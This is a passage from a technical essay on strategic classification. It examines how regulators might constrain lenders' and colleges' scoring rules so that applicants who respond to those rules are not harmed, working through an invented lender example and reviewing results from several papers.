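# Regulating algorithmic decision makers to protect the people they evaluate when those people respond to the rules

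## Who is protected, from what, and why people's responses matter

Lenders, colleges and employers often decide whom to accept using a score that a computer program calculates from facts about each person, such as past payments, grades or years of work. People who know or guess how the score works change their behavior to raise it. Some of these changes help them, some only waste their time, and under a badly chosen rule people can end up worse off even as their scores rise. Researchers in computer science and economics study this under the names "strategic classification" and "incentive-aware machine learning". Their results bear on what governments can require of a scoring rule so that people are not harmed by responding to it.

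The decision maker is the lender, college or employer that scores people and selects some of them. An applicant is a person it scores (technical papers say "agent"). The regulator is a public body that can set conditions on the decision maker's rule. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest formal treatment of all three. Its regulator is "benevolent", meaning that it exists to safeguard applicants. This is an idealisation, because real regulators must also consider budgets and lobbies.

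In the model, the regulator first limits which decision rules the decision maker may publish. The decision maker then publishes its rule, meaning the weight it puts on each feature of an applicant, and applicants read the rule and change their features. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side (here the decision maker) commits first and the other (the applicants) replies. The decision maker then computes the scores and selects applicants. The outcome, such as loan repayment or college grades, comes later. Because of this order, a decision maker usually learns its weights from people who had no reason to respond to them. It also sees outcomes only for those it selected, so a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

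People's responses to such rules are well documented. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. They changed their behaviour, especially where it was easier to change (text messages more than calls). Once participants knew the rule, standard models predicted 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% worse for a model that allowed for manipulation in advance.

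This can harm other applicants as well as the decision maker. In April 2023 the online labour platform Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job post, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback then fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the platform rose by 22%. Newcomers have little or no reputation score. Galdin and Silbert, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, and Cui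 and colleagues saw no change in total hiring or wages after the tool was introduced, so any harm is probably in who gets the work.

### Gaming and improvement

A strategic response is any change that applicants make to their features because of the rule. The response is improvement if it also makes the real outcome better, and gaming if it raises the score without changing the outcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), an overview of the field, gives everyday examples of both. A borrower becomes more creditworthy by paying off old debt, but not by taking out more credit cards. Similarly, a student who studies harder to get into a college becomes a better candidate, while one who switches schools for a higher class rank does not.

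The difference depends on whether a feature causes the outcome or only predicts it. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that parents who learn that a college counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) use lending as their running example in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Income may affect whether someone repays, while education may only predict repayment because social background shapes both education and repayment.

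Intuition is an unreliable guide to which features cause the outcome a decision maker wants and which are only correlated with it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) cites evidence that rewarding punctuality does not make workers more productive, though one might expect it to. The paper also gives the example of a software company that scores candidates on their contributions to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the rule will improve the candidates. But if good engineers just tend to write more of it, candidates will contribute more code without becoming better engineers. The company's past data could look the same in either case.

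Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average outcome before. If the difference is positive, the rule "incentivizes improvement"; otherwise, it "incentivizes gaming". The second label covers both responses that make the outcome worse and responses that don't change it. That may be fine for a decision maker concerned with accuracy, but a regulator has reason to distinguish responses that waste people's effort from responses that harm them.

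A regulator cannot rely on banning features that do not cause the outcome, because scoring such a feature can still lead people to improve. In an example from Miller and colleagues, practice causes ability, ability causes a test result, and the employer scores only the test. The test result causes nothing, but if practising and raising the result together takes less effort than raising the result alone, candidates will practise and their ability will go up. The effect of a rule therefore depends on how much effort each response takes as well as on what causes what. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does not sort features into causal and non-causal in advance, on the ground that this requires knowledge decision makers often lack. In its model, gaming and improvement occur side by side, and which responses count as gaming depends on the rule in use.

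This way of thinking came late to the field. Hardt and colleagues modeled the problem as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who may alter the input at a cost. The Jury aims to classify people correctly as they were before any change, so every adaptation counts as gaming by definition. Miller and colleagues introduced the language of cause and effect and proved that designing a rule to produce improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. They also note older roots in work on lending risk from 1997 and in a 2018 article by the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky. Podimata's overview sorts the literature into robustness (how to stay accurate when people game), fairness (which groups bear the costs), and improvement and causality. Protecting applicants draws mainly on the last and partly on fairness. Podimata also observes that the field has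 yet to find a concrete domain where its theory can be used.

### The model, and an invented lender

In this invented example, a lender scores applicants on how many debt-counselling sessions they have attended and how many payments they have made on time. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are made up. The notation follows Vo and colleagues, slightly simplified to cover one decision maker.

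| Symbol | Meaning | For the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | decision rule: the published weights on the features | the lender chooses it |
| θ* | causal weights: how much the outcome changes when each feature really changes, other things equal | (0.4, 0.9) |
| b | baseline: an applicant's features before any response | differs between people |
| a | effort, with one entry for each kind | the applicant chooses it |
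| E | effort conversion: how far each kind of effort moves each feature | diag(2, 1) |
| γ | response strength: how much applicants care about the score | 1 |
| o | everything else about a person that affects the outcome | unseen, and related to b |

The entry diag(2, 1) is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of effort moves the counselling feature by two units or the payments feature by one. After responding, an applicant has features x = b + Ea. The score, θᵀx, is the sum of each feature times its published weight. The outcome is the same sum with the causal weights, plus o.

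Vo and colleagues assume that applicants weigh the score they gain against half the square of their effort, so that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before:

u(a) = γθᵀ(b + Ea) − ½aᵀa

The part γθᵀb does not depend on effort. An extra bit of effort adds to the rest at the rate γEᵀθ and costs at the rate a. The best response is where the two rates are equal:

a = γEᵀθ

Because the cost curves upward, this point is a maximum. The formula doesn't contain the baseline b, so strong and weak applicants make the same effort. This follows from assuming that everyone has the same E and γ and cares about the score itself. In the original game of Hardt and colleagues, people care only about passing the threshold, and those who would need more effort to reach it than passing is worth to them stay where they are.

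The response moves the features by Ea = γEEᵀθ. To find the effect on the outcome, multiply by the causal weights:

change in outcome = γθᵀEEᵀθ* = γθᵀv, where v = EEᵀθ*

The vector v is the improvement direction. Among rules of a given length (the square root of the sum of squared weights), the one pointing along v raises outcomes most through people's responses. For the lender, EEᵀ = diag(4, 1), so v = (4 × 0.4, 1 × 0.9) = (1.6, 0.9).

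On-time payments matter more than twice as much for repayment as counselling does, but the improvement direction v puts more weight on counselling. Effort converts more easily into counselling, so people put more effort into it, and each unit of that effort moves the feature further. If the lender must choose a rule of length one, weights proportional to the true causal weights raise the outcome by 1.47, while weights proportional to v raise it by 1.84. Weighting features by their true causal effects therefore does not always help people most.

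Both of the lender's features cause repayment. If the lender added a third feature with a causal weight of zero, such as the number of credit cards, any effort to change it would be gaming. The college example in Vo and colleagues contains such a feature. Their simulations centre on causal weights of 0.5 for high-school grades and zero for the SAT, the American admissions test. Earlier researchers had inferred these values from real data. With these weights, if a college rewards SAT scores, applicants put a great deal of effort into preparing for the test without becoming better students.

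### Three meanings of welfare

The literature contains at least three answers to what a regulator should protect, and the same phrase can refer to different ones. The first is the later outcome, such as whether people repay. The second is the selection chance, the probability that a given applicant gets the loan or the place. The third is the applicant's own gain, minus the effort it took.

Vo and colleagues define "agent welfare" as the outcome and the chance of selection together. Their model uses effort to explain how people respond, but does not subtract its cost from the welfare that the regulator protects. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025), does subtract it. It calls a response "non-harmful" if the benefit from the new prediction, minus the cost of changing, leaves the applicant at least as well off as not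 changing. In *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024), Xie and Zhang use "agent welfare" to mean the extent to which a rule underestimates people, and count improvement as "social welfare". They show that these two and the decision maker's accuracy can all be optimized together only under restrictive conditions. Milli and colleagues had earlier proposed "social burden" in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), defined as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. This burden tends to grow as an institution makes its rule more accurate against gaming.

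These differences have consequences when places are limited. Suppose the invented lender has money for half its applicants, lends to the half with the highest scores, and publishes the weights (0.6, 0.8). Everyone responds with effort (1.2, 0.8). Everyone's score rises by 2.08 and everyone's prospective repayment by 1.68, at a cost in effort of 1.04 each. Since all scores rise by the same amount, the ranking stays as it was, and the same people get loans as would have got them had nobody done anything. The outcome is better, the selection chance has not moved, and if what applicants wanted was the loan, each of them is 1.04 worse off. Nobody can escape by refusing to take part, because an applicant who makes no effort drops down the ranking. (The formula for u(a) would report a net gain of 1.04, but only because it treats a higher score as valuable in itself.)

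Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic Ranking*, prove a general version for applicants who differ in a single skill and face the same cost of effort. In every equilibrium, applicants end up with the same chances of admission that their original ranks would have given them. Their average welfare equals the share of applicants admitted minus the average cost of effort, so when the number of places is fixed, applicants as a group do best when they make the least effort. Making admissions partly random reduces the pressure on applicants but leaves the school worse off. A regulator here would want strong incentives if it looked at outcomes, but weak ones if it looked at net gain.

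The conflict is less serious if the better outcome itself benefits the applicant. Liu and colleagues assume that applicants gain nothing from effort except a higher rank. Góis and colleagues also count long-term consequences, and find that applicants may be better off facing a decision maker that anticipates their responses, even where they seem to lose in the short term. Liu and colleagues' assumption looks too harsh for the lender's applicants, since a year of on-time payments is useful even to someone this lender turns down. It looks about right for a student who spent the year practicing for the SAT, if raising an SAT score improves nothing else.

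## When the decision maker's best rule makes outcomes worse

The invented lender accepts only some applicants, and it chooses which weights to publish so that those people will repay. It can select people who would have repaid anyway, or it can give everyone a reason to become better at repaying. Vo and colleagues show that these aims can call for different weights. If they conflict badly enough, the rule that serves the lender best leaves people with worse prospects than if nobody had responded to it.

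### Deriving the best rule

An applicant's outcome is θ*ᵀx + o, and after the response the features are x = b + Ea. Averaging over the people whom the lender selects, and separating what was there beforehand from what the response added, gives

average outcome = average of (θ*ᵀb + o) + average of θ*ᵀEa

The first average is the prior quality of the people selected. The second is their improvement, which can be negative. This split is exact whenever outcomes are linear in the features.

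Improvement is γθᵀv, as before, because everyone in the model makes the same effort whether or not the lender selects them. Prior quality is harder, because a change in the weights changes who gets in, and no general formula covers that. Vo and colleagues assume that prior quality is a linear function of the weights, αᵀθ + β. The vector α is the selection effect: each entry is the amount by which prior quality rises when the weight on that feature goes up by one. The constant β does not depend on the rule. The lender's objective is then

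Q(θ) = αᵀθ + β + γθᵀv = (α + γv)ᵀθ + β

This has no maximum unless something limits the size of the weights, since doubling a good rule would always make it better. Vo and colleagues cap the length of θ at one. The product (α + γv)ᵀθ equals the length of α + γv, times the length of θ, times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when θ is as long as the cap allows and points the same way as α + γv:

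best rule = (α + γv) / |α + γv|

By the paper's Theorem 3.1, the best rule is a compromise between α, which brings in people who were already good, and v, which makes people better. The more strongly people respond, the more weight the rule gives v.

The conflict exists only because the lender selects among applicants. Earlier work in this line modeled decision makers who cared about the average outcome of all applicants. The prior quality of that whole group is the same under any rule, so α drops out and the best rule is v scaled to length one, which is also the rule a regulator concerned with outcomes would want.

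A lender can also reach its best rule without understanding any of this. Because Q is linear in the weights, the lender can publish a range of rules, record how its borrowers repay under each, and fit an ordinary regression. The regression returns α + γv as a single vector, so the lender can't tell how much comes from picking people and how much from changing them, and it could adopt a harmful rule in good faith.

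### When the two aims agree

Vo and colleagues show that the lender's best rule is also the one that improves people most if α = (k − γ)v for some positive k (their Corollary 3.2). In that case, α + γv equals kv, which points in the same direction as v.

If k is larger than γ, α and v point the same way, and one rule both picks the best people and improves them most. If k is smaller than γ, α points directly away from v, but people respond strongly enough to outweigh it. The lender then still chooses the rule that improves people most, even though that rule selects the people with the lowest prior quality. Both cases require α and v to lie on the same line. There is no reason to expect that in real data with two or more features, so a lender will usually give up some improvement to get better selection.

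Giving up some improvement is not the same as causing a decline. Outcomes fall under the best rule only if (α + γv)ᵀv is negative, which means

αᵀv < −γ|v|²

So outcomes decline only if α points against v strongly enough to outweigh people's responses. Stronger responses make a decline less likely, because a lender has more to gain from improving applicants who respond a lot.

### A lender that penalises counselling

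People who seek debt counselling have often had trouble with debt. A lender that rewards counselling will therefore tend to select riskier borrowers, even though the counselling helps them. Suppose α = (−3, 0.5) for the invented lender, which makes the selection effect of counselling strongly negative. The causal weight of counselling is still +0.4, and v = (1.6, 0.9) and γ = 1 as before.

Then α + γv = (−1.4, 1.4), which scales to (−0.71, 0.71) at length one, so the best rule penalises counselling. Applicants respond with effort (−1.41, 0.71), which lowers counselling by 2.83 and raises on-time payments by 0.71. The effect on repayment is 0.4 × (−2.83) + 0.9 × 0.71, a fall of about half a unit. The lender accepts this loss because the people it selects are so much better to begin with. Everyone responds in the same way, so the people it turns down suffer the same decline without getting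 a loan.

The table compares this rule with some alternatives, leaving out the constant β.

| Rule | Weights (counselling, payments) | Prior quality | Improvement | Lender's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender's best rule | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.47 | −0.49 | 1.98 |
| Rule at right angles to v | (−0.49, 0.87) | 1.91 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Counselling ignored | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Causal weights | (0.40, 0.90) | −0.75 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
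| v scaled to length one | (0.87, 0.49) | −2.37 | 1.84 | −0.53 |

The causal weights again improve people less than v does. They are also expensive for the lender, though less so than v.

The decline depends on how much people care about the score. Here αᵀv is −4.35 and |v|² is 3.37, so the lender's best rule would stop lowering outcomes if γ were above about 1.29. The model also assumes that avoiding a counselling session takes as much effort as attending an extra one. Avoidance is presumably easier in real life, in which case people would avoid counselling more and the decline would be larger.

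### The proposed requirement

Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator require the cosine of the angle between the decision maker's best rule and v to be positive. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The reason this works is short. The change in outcomes is

γθᵀv = γ × |θ| × |v| × cos(θ, v)

The two lengths are positive, and so is γ as long as people care about the score at all, so the change has the same sign as the cosine. A regulator that knows v can work out this sign for a published rule without knowing α, γ or anything else about the lender's business.

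The requirement reduces the invented lender's total only slightly, from 1.98 to 1.91, a loss of under 4%. But the lender moves to the rule at right angles to v, where improvement is zero. Because the objective is linear, whenever the lender's preferred rule fails the requirement, its best alternative is at the edge of what the regulator permits, where people do not improve. In the example, each applicant still gives up counselling and works at on-time payments, at a cost of 0.86, but the two effects on repayment cancel out.

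Strictly speaking, the lender has no best permitted rule, because the cosine must be greater than zero and the lender can always do slightly better by moving it closer to zero. A workable requirement would need a minimum above zero. With a minimum of 0.1, the lender's total is 1.84 and outcomes rise by 0.18, while a minimum of 0.5 gives the lender 1.38 and raises outcomes by 0.92. The lender's total falls slowly as outcomes first improve, then faster as they improve further.

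A cruder requirement does nearly as well here. If the regulator forbids a negative weight on counselling, the lender does best by ignoring counselling, and outcomes rise by 0.90. The regulator needs to know only that counselling doesn't hurt. This works because each kind of effort in the example changes only one feature. If one kind of effort changed several features, a rule without negative weights could still lower outcomes.

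### How far the result holds

The model measures decline against a world in which nobody responds. This standard is easy to meet, and the baseline is hard to observe because people are nearly always responding to some rule already. Suppose the lender currently ignores counselling, so that people are 0.90 better off than with no response. The lender could switch to a rule just inside the cosine requirement, which would comply but eliminate almost all of that gain. To prevent a decline from present conditions, a regulator would have to compare the new rule with the current one.

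The wording also needs repair. Vo and colleagues apply the condition to the decision maker's *best* rule. That rule follows from α, γ and v, and nobody can order a lender to have a different α, since α is a fact about which people have which features. The same is true of the condition under which the two aims agree, which the paper in places treats as a regulation that decision makers must comply with. What a regulator can restrict is the rule that the lender actually publishes, and the calculations above read the requirement in that way. (A regulator might also change the circumstances themselves, for example by subsidising counselling.)

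The most serious weakness is the assumption that prior quality is linear in the weights. Suppose the lender ranks applicants by score and lends to the top half. Because everyone responds equally, doubling every weight doesn't change their order, so the same people get loans and their prior quality is the same. But under the linear formula, αᵀθ doubles. Both can be true only if αᵀθ is zero, and it is zero under every rule only if α is zero. So exact linearity is compatible with a pure ranking rule only when there is no selection effect, and then there is no conflict to regulate.

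Vo and colleagues also rely on this indifference to scale in their method for estimating the causal weights. They defend linearity as an approximation over a small range of rules, and argue that dropping the assumption would complicate the analysis without changing its implications. This seems right for the trade-off, since the objective can be split into prior quality and improvement without assuming linearity.

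The decline in outcomes is a less secure result. If a lender only ranks applicants, halving all the weights in a rule that lowers outcomes would select the same people and halve the decline. The lender would therefore prefer ever smaller weights, so within the model such a rule can never be the lender's best. But this argument depends on applicants caring about points of score, as the formula for their utility assumes. Real applicants mostly care about getting the loan, so a small lead when scores are close together is worth as much to them as a large lead when scores are spread out. The argument also fails if the lender has to keep the length of its weight vector fixed. The decline is therefore a real possibility for a lender with a fixed scale or a fixed pass mark, but the formula for the best rule shouldn't be taken literally for a lender that simply ranks.

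### The simulated college

Vo and colleagues test the theorem on a simulated college that admits the top half of its applicants. Advantaged applicants have higher average SAT scores (1000 against 800) and school grades (2.2 against 1.8) than disadvantaged applicants, and they also have an unseen advantage in college. The authors estimate the best rule by regression, scale it to the same length as the estimated causal weights, and compare the average college grades of the students admitted under each.

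The best rule comes out ahead, as the theorem predicts, but by an amount a college would hardly notice. It gives an average of 2.530 grade points and the causal weights give 2.511, each with a standard error of 0.006. Weights from an ordinary regression on admitted students also give 2.511. The gap of 0.019 is less than 1% of the average, and only a little over twice its standard error if the two figures are independent.

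The set-up also limits what the simulation can show about harm. Only school grades affect college results, and each kind of effort changes either grades or SAT scores but not both. As a result, v points in the same direction as the causal weights, which are therefore already the rule that improves students most. The extra 0.019 can only come from admitting students who were better to start with. A plot of many simulated rules confirms that none of them maximises both prior quality and improvement. However, the comparison of averages measures the college's results and does not test whether students end up worse than if they had not responded.

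If real colleges were like this one, a regulator could have them use the causal weights with almost no loss. One simulated college with a single causal feature is weak evidence for that, and the invented lender shows that the loss can be much larger when selection effects are large. The simulation is a little more reassuring about linearity, because the estimated best rule still did best even though the authors' plots show that prior quality is not fully linear in the weights.

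### Groups that differ, and effort of the wrong kind

Even a decision maker that aims only to help people can make some of them worse off. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) studies a decision maker that chooses its rule to maximise the total improvement of two groups. It does not publish the rule, so people infer it from their peers' scores, and each group learns only part of it. The groups also differ in how hard it is for them to change their features.

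In one of their examples, only the second of two features affects the outcome. One group benefits when the rule puts a negative weight on the first feature. The other group has learned only about the first feature, so it responds by lowering it. The easiest way for this group to do that also lowers the second feature, which makes its outcomes worse. In this example, the group that benefits gains about thirteen times as much as the other loses. The rule would easily satisfy a cosine requirement based on the average applicant.

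Unequal information alone is not enough to cause such a decline. Bechavod and colleagues prove that neither group is harmed if the groups' costs are proportional to each other, whatever each group knows, or if the two groups' knowledge doesn't overlap. In experiments on Taiwanese credit data and the Adult income dataset, no group declined when all groups had the same costs, but some did when the costs differed. The costs were assumptions, so we can't infer from the experiments how often this happens to real borrowers.

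The same paper contains a good argument for the causal weights, although it also finds that they don't generally maximise total improvement. If everyone knows the rule, the causal weights harm no group. In the lender's notation, the change in outcomes under θ* is γθ*ᵀEEᵀθ*, which equals γ times the squared length of Eᵀθ*. A squared length cannot be negative, whatever E is. This holds however much groups differ in how their effort converts into features, so a regulator that knows θ* doesn't need to know those differences. The rule along v gives a larger average improvement but doesn't guarantee this protection when groups differ. I think this protection is a stronger reason for a regulator to favour causal weights than their accuracy, because it requires less information about applicants.

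A regulator may also care about how people improve. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* that a feature can cause the outcome and still be the wrong thing to encourage. Cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease, and a patient can lower it with medication or a better diet. Both are improvements, but a doctor may prefer the diet because it prevents the problem and avoids side effects. A rule can have a positive cosine with v and still push people towards medication.

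Designing a rule around desirable effort is much harder than meeting the cosine requirement, which is a single linear inequality once v is known. Efthymiou and colleagues show that the design problem is in general non-convex, which roughly means that a search can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but still far from the best. The problem becomes convex, and so tractable, when there is only one feature to encourage. Publishing the rule clearly also matters, because applicants who are unsure of the rule, or of how features affect each other, tend to change the features that they expect to matter more and are more certain about, which may not be the desirable ones.

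### Decision makers with other objectives

The lender in Vo and colleagues' model wants good outcomes among the people it selects. Many institutions aim for accuracy instead, which changes the results. For example, Góis and colleagues found a long-term gain for applicants. An institution that anticipates people's responses accepts fewer of them, so applicants gain only if they would later lose something from an approval that goes wrong, such as a home after a default.

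They derive how large that later loss must be for applicants to benefit on average. It has to exceed

(extra effort + value of approval × share who lose approval) / share spared a failed approval

The stricter institution spares two groups the later loss from a failed loan, namely applicants who now improve instead of gaming and applicants who would have defaulted but are now refused. Suppose an approval is worth 1 and the extra effort averages 0.05 per applicant. Suppose also that 10% of all applicants switch from gaming to improvement, 5% lose an approval that would have ended in default, and 2% lose one that would have gone well. Applicants are then better off on average if the later loss exceeds (0.05 + 0.07) / 0.15 = 0.8. They can therefore benefit from the stricter institution even when the loss from a failed loan is smaller than the value of an approval.

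Góis and colleagues also find a case where accuracy and improvement fully align. Suppose good enough causal features guarantee a good outcome whatever a person's hidden circumstances, and everyone can manage the effort needed to reach that level. Then a rule using only causal features makes no errors after people respond, because its threshold is high enough that anyone who meets it will succeed, and people meet it by improving. The condition on effort is demanding and seems unlikely to hold for a borrower whose income would have to double.

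Without such conditions, a decision maker that wants only accuracy may prefer people to behave badly. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) models people who choose whether to comply with a standard and a decision maker who sees only a noisy signal of their choice. In the paper's main example, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The most accurate rule that rewards high signals is right 85% of the time and raises compliance to 91%. A rule that rewards only very low signals is right 87% of the time but lowers compliance to 7%. The second rule is more accurate because it makes people more predictable. Few people comply and few get the reward, so the decision maker is right about most of them.

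Penn and Patty identify objectives under which the best rule never discourages compliance in this way. Whatever decision a person receives, the designer must like it at least as much if that person complied. The designer must also not prefer to be wrong about both compliers and non-compliers. Accuracy fails the first condition, because a designer who cares only about being right would rather refuse a non-complier than a complier. A designer who wants to accept people only when they are sufficiently likely to have complied meets the conditions. If any of the conditions fails, a rule that discourages compliance is optimal for some population. Penn and Patty write in their conclusion that some objectives can make harmful equilibria "inevitable", but they prove only that such equilibria are possible.

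By these conditions, a lender that profits from repaid loans, loses money on defaults and doesn't care what happens to the people it refuses should not make outcomes worse. The invented lender has much the same interests and still does. The models differ in what the decision maker can see. Penn and Patty's designer sees a single signal, and a higher signal always means the person is more likely to have complied. The invented lender sees counselling, which is a sign of past trouble but also helps people repay, so it has a reason to penalise something that does people good.

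## When a cut in someone's chance of selection is unjust

A rule can improve everyone's prospects of repaying and still lead to some people being denied loans, because new weights change who scores well. Vo and colleagues treat this as a second harm, separate from a decline in outcomes. They compare an applicant's chance of selection under the decision maker's own best rule with their chance under the causal weights θ*. If the best rule gives the lower chance, they say the rule reduces it "unjustly", because the rule relies on incorrect predictions of how people will do.

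In Corollary 3.3, the paper limits the share of applicants whose chance of selection can fall by more than a given amount, but it does not propose to rule out every such loss.

### The bound

The corollary assumes that everyone responds alike and that the decision maker chooses between only these two rules. It has four further conditions:

- The causal weights have a length of at most one, so they fall within the cap on the size of a rule.
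- The selection effect α lies on the same line as the improvement direction v, in such a way that the best rule is v scaled to length one.
- Applicants' baselines follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread σ in every feature and no correlation between features.
- An applicant's selection chance depends only on the score, rises with it, and never rises by more than L per point of score.

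Then, for any loss M,

share losing more than M ≤ Φ((−M/L − λ) / (σ|θ_best − θ*|))

where λ = γ(θ_bestᵀEEᵀθ_best − θ*ᵀEEᵀθ*), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

In the proof, moving from the causal weights θ* to the best rule θ_best changes the score of an applicant with baseline b by bᵀ(θ_best − θ*) + λ. The first term comes from applying the new weights to the applicant's baseline, and can be positive or negative. The second term, λ, is the extra score that people gain by responding to the best rule instead of the causal weights. It is the same for everyone, and Vo and colleagues prove that it is never negative under their conditions.

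An applicant's chance of selection can fall by more than M only if their score falls by more than M/L. The baseline part must therefore lower the score by more than M/L + λ. Across applicants, this reduction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ|θ_best − θ*|, which gives the formula. So the bound is tight when people respond strongly, selection is gradual, applicants start out alike, or the two rules are similar.

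For the invented lender, θ* = (0.4, 0.9) has length 0.98, and v scaled to length one is (0.87, 0.49). The distance between the two rules is 0.62, and λ is 1.83 times γ. The example uses σ = 1, L = 0.25 (the steepest slope of the standard logistic curve) and M = 0.1 (a loss of ten percentage points). With γ = 1, the bound is Φ(−3.57), or about 0.0002. With γ = 0.1, it is Φ(−0.93), or about 0.18. The guarantee is therefore nearly complete when people respond strongly (γ = 1), but weak when they respond a tenth as much.

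An applicant might be one unit below average on counselling and two units above average on payments. The new weights lower this applicant's score by 1.29. If γ = 1, the extra response more than offsets the loss, and the score ends 0.54 higher. If γ = 0.1, the score ends 1.11 lower, and the chance of selection can fall by up to 28 percentage points.

The bound depends heavily on the condition that baselines centre on zero. Suppose the average applicant starts with four units of on-time payments and no counselling. The best rule puts less weight on payments, so before anyone responds the average score drops by 1.64, which is most of λ. The bound at γ = 1 then rises from 0.0002 to 0.17. The simulated college in the same paper also has baselines that do not centre on zero, since its applicants' average SAT score is about 900.

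### Why the bound does not cover the lender that penalises counselling

The lender with α = (−3, 0.5) fails the second condition because its α points well away from the line through v, so the corollary does not apply to its best rule, (−0.71, 0.71). The corollary protects selection chances only where the decision maker's interests already produce the greatest possible improvement, so it does not cover the rules that a regulator has most reason to worry about.

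The proof uses the second condition only to identify the best rule and to show that λ is not negative, so one can still put the penalising rule into the formula. At γ = 1, λ is 1.05 and the bound is about 0.10. λ is positive here because applicants raise their scores by giving up counselling, which makes them worse at repaying. These gains count as protection in the formula, so the bound looks more tolerable than it is.

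### When the number of places is fixed

Even under the rule along v, most of λ comes from inflated scores. At γ = 1, that rule raises scores by 3.28 and repayment by 1.84, while the causal weights raise both by 1.45. The change of rule therefore adds 1.83 to applicants' scores but only 0.39 to their actual repayment. The corollary assumes that the lender keeps its selection curve fixed and accepts many more people. A lender that noticed the inflation would raise its pass mark. If it raised the mark just enough to cancel the part of λ that doesn't reflect higher repayment, the bound would rise from 0.0002 to 0.10.

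If the lender has money for only half its applicants, λ gives no protection. An equal rise in everyone's score doesn't change the ranking, so only the baseline part of each person's change counts. The bound becomes 0.26 however strongly people respond.

If the lender accepts the top half of applicants with a sharp cut-off, the share of accepted applicants who lose their place is exactly the angle between the two rules divided by 180 degrees. The angle between θ* and v is about 37 degrees, so about one in five of the people who would have got a loan under the causal weights no longer gets one, and an equal number of others take their places. Under the rule that penalises counselling, nearly two in five lose their place. The applicant with the good payment record falls from the 92nd percentile to the 54th under the rule along v, and would be refused a loan if the lender could fund only 40%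 of applicants.

The conditions are also hard to meet together when the number of places is fixed. Suppose a lender accepts the top half of applicants, baselines are as the corollary requires, and hidden background has no connection with the features. The selection effect then points along θ*, so it can lie on the same line as v only if v and θ* share a direction. In that case, switching rules changes nobody's rank. If their directions differ, as they do for the invented lender, the conditions can hold together only if hidden background is connected with the features in a way that exactly makes up the difference.

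Vo and colleagues do not discuss this limit, though their simulated college admits a fixed half of its applicants. The corollary may still be useful for lenders that can expand, but it gives very little protection to people applying to colleges and employers, which have a set number of places or jobs.

### Are the causal weights the right benchmark?

So far, the causal weights have been the fair standard, and any shortfall from them has counted as a loss. Vo and colleagues justify this standard partly by accuracy, objecting that the best rule's predictions are "consistently inaccurate". But when a person's background affects both their features and their outcome, the causal weights are not the most accurate predictor either.

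Suppose the invented lender's applicants who are one unit above average on counselling have a hidden background that lowers repayment by 0.6 on average. Attending another session would still raise an applicant's repayment by 0.4, so the most accurate linear rule gives counselling a weight of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Someone who arrives with one more session than another applicant will therefore repay 0.2 less on average. If the hidden part of repayment has variance one, the mean squared error is 1 with the causal weights and 0.64 with the predictive weights, so a lender that wants to know who will repay has good reason to prefer the predictive weights.

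The gap is larger in the simulated college. Advantaged students' school grades are 0.4 better on average, and school grades have a causal weight of 0.5, so the causal weights put these students 0.2 grade points ahead. Their unseen advantage in college adds a full grade point, so the real difference is 1.2 grade points, and the causal weights leave out five-sixths of it.

Calling a cut in someone's chance of selection unjust has to rest on the moral view that a decision maker should judge people by what produces results and not by what tends to accompany them. This view has a lot in its favor. When the predictive rule rejects someone for having sought counselling, that person is penalized for the record of other people who sought it. The rule also discourages people from seeking counselling that would help them. Bechavod and colleagues proved that the causal weights do not lower any group's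 outcomes when everyone knows the rule.

The first of two serious objections is that ignoring background does not remove its effects. If the lender accepts people who then default, some of them lose their homes, and others who would have repaid go without loans. An example from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* shows how hard the choice can be. Careless job applicants make more grammatical errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers of English. The errors presumably do not cause bad work, so the causal weights would ignore them. This spares the non-native speakers but discards evidence about how careful the other applicants are.

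The other objection is that causal features can depend on privilege. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that measures that seem to reflect individual effort still favour people who can change them more easily. A student with a quiet room and a tutor gets better grades, and those grades may cause better results in college.

The moral view seems sound as a limit on what a lender may count against someone, but it is much less convincing as a measure of how large a chance of selection each person is owed. The rule along v departs from the causal weights only to encourage improvement, and the applicants whose chances it lowers have no obvious claim to the exact ranking that θ* would give them. A regulator that adopts this benchmark should defend it as a judgment about fairness, because accuracy does not support it.

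### What it costs to be accepted

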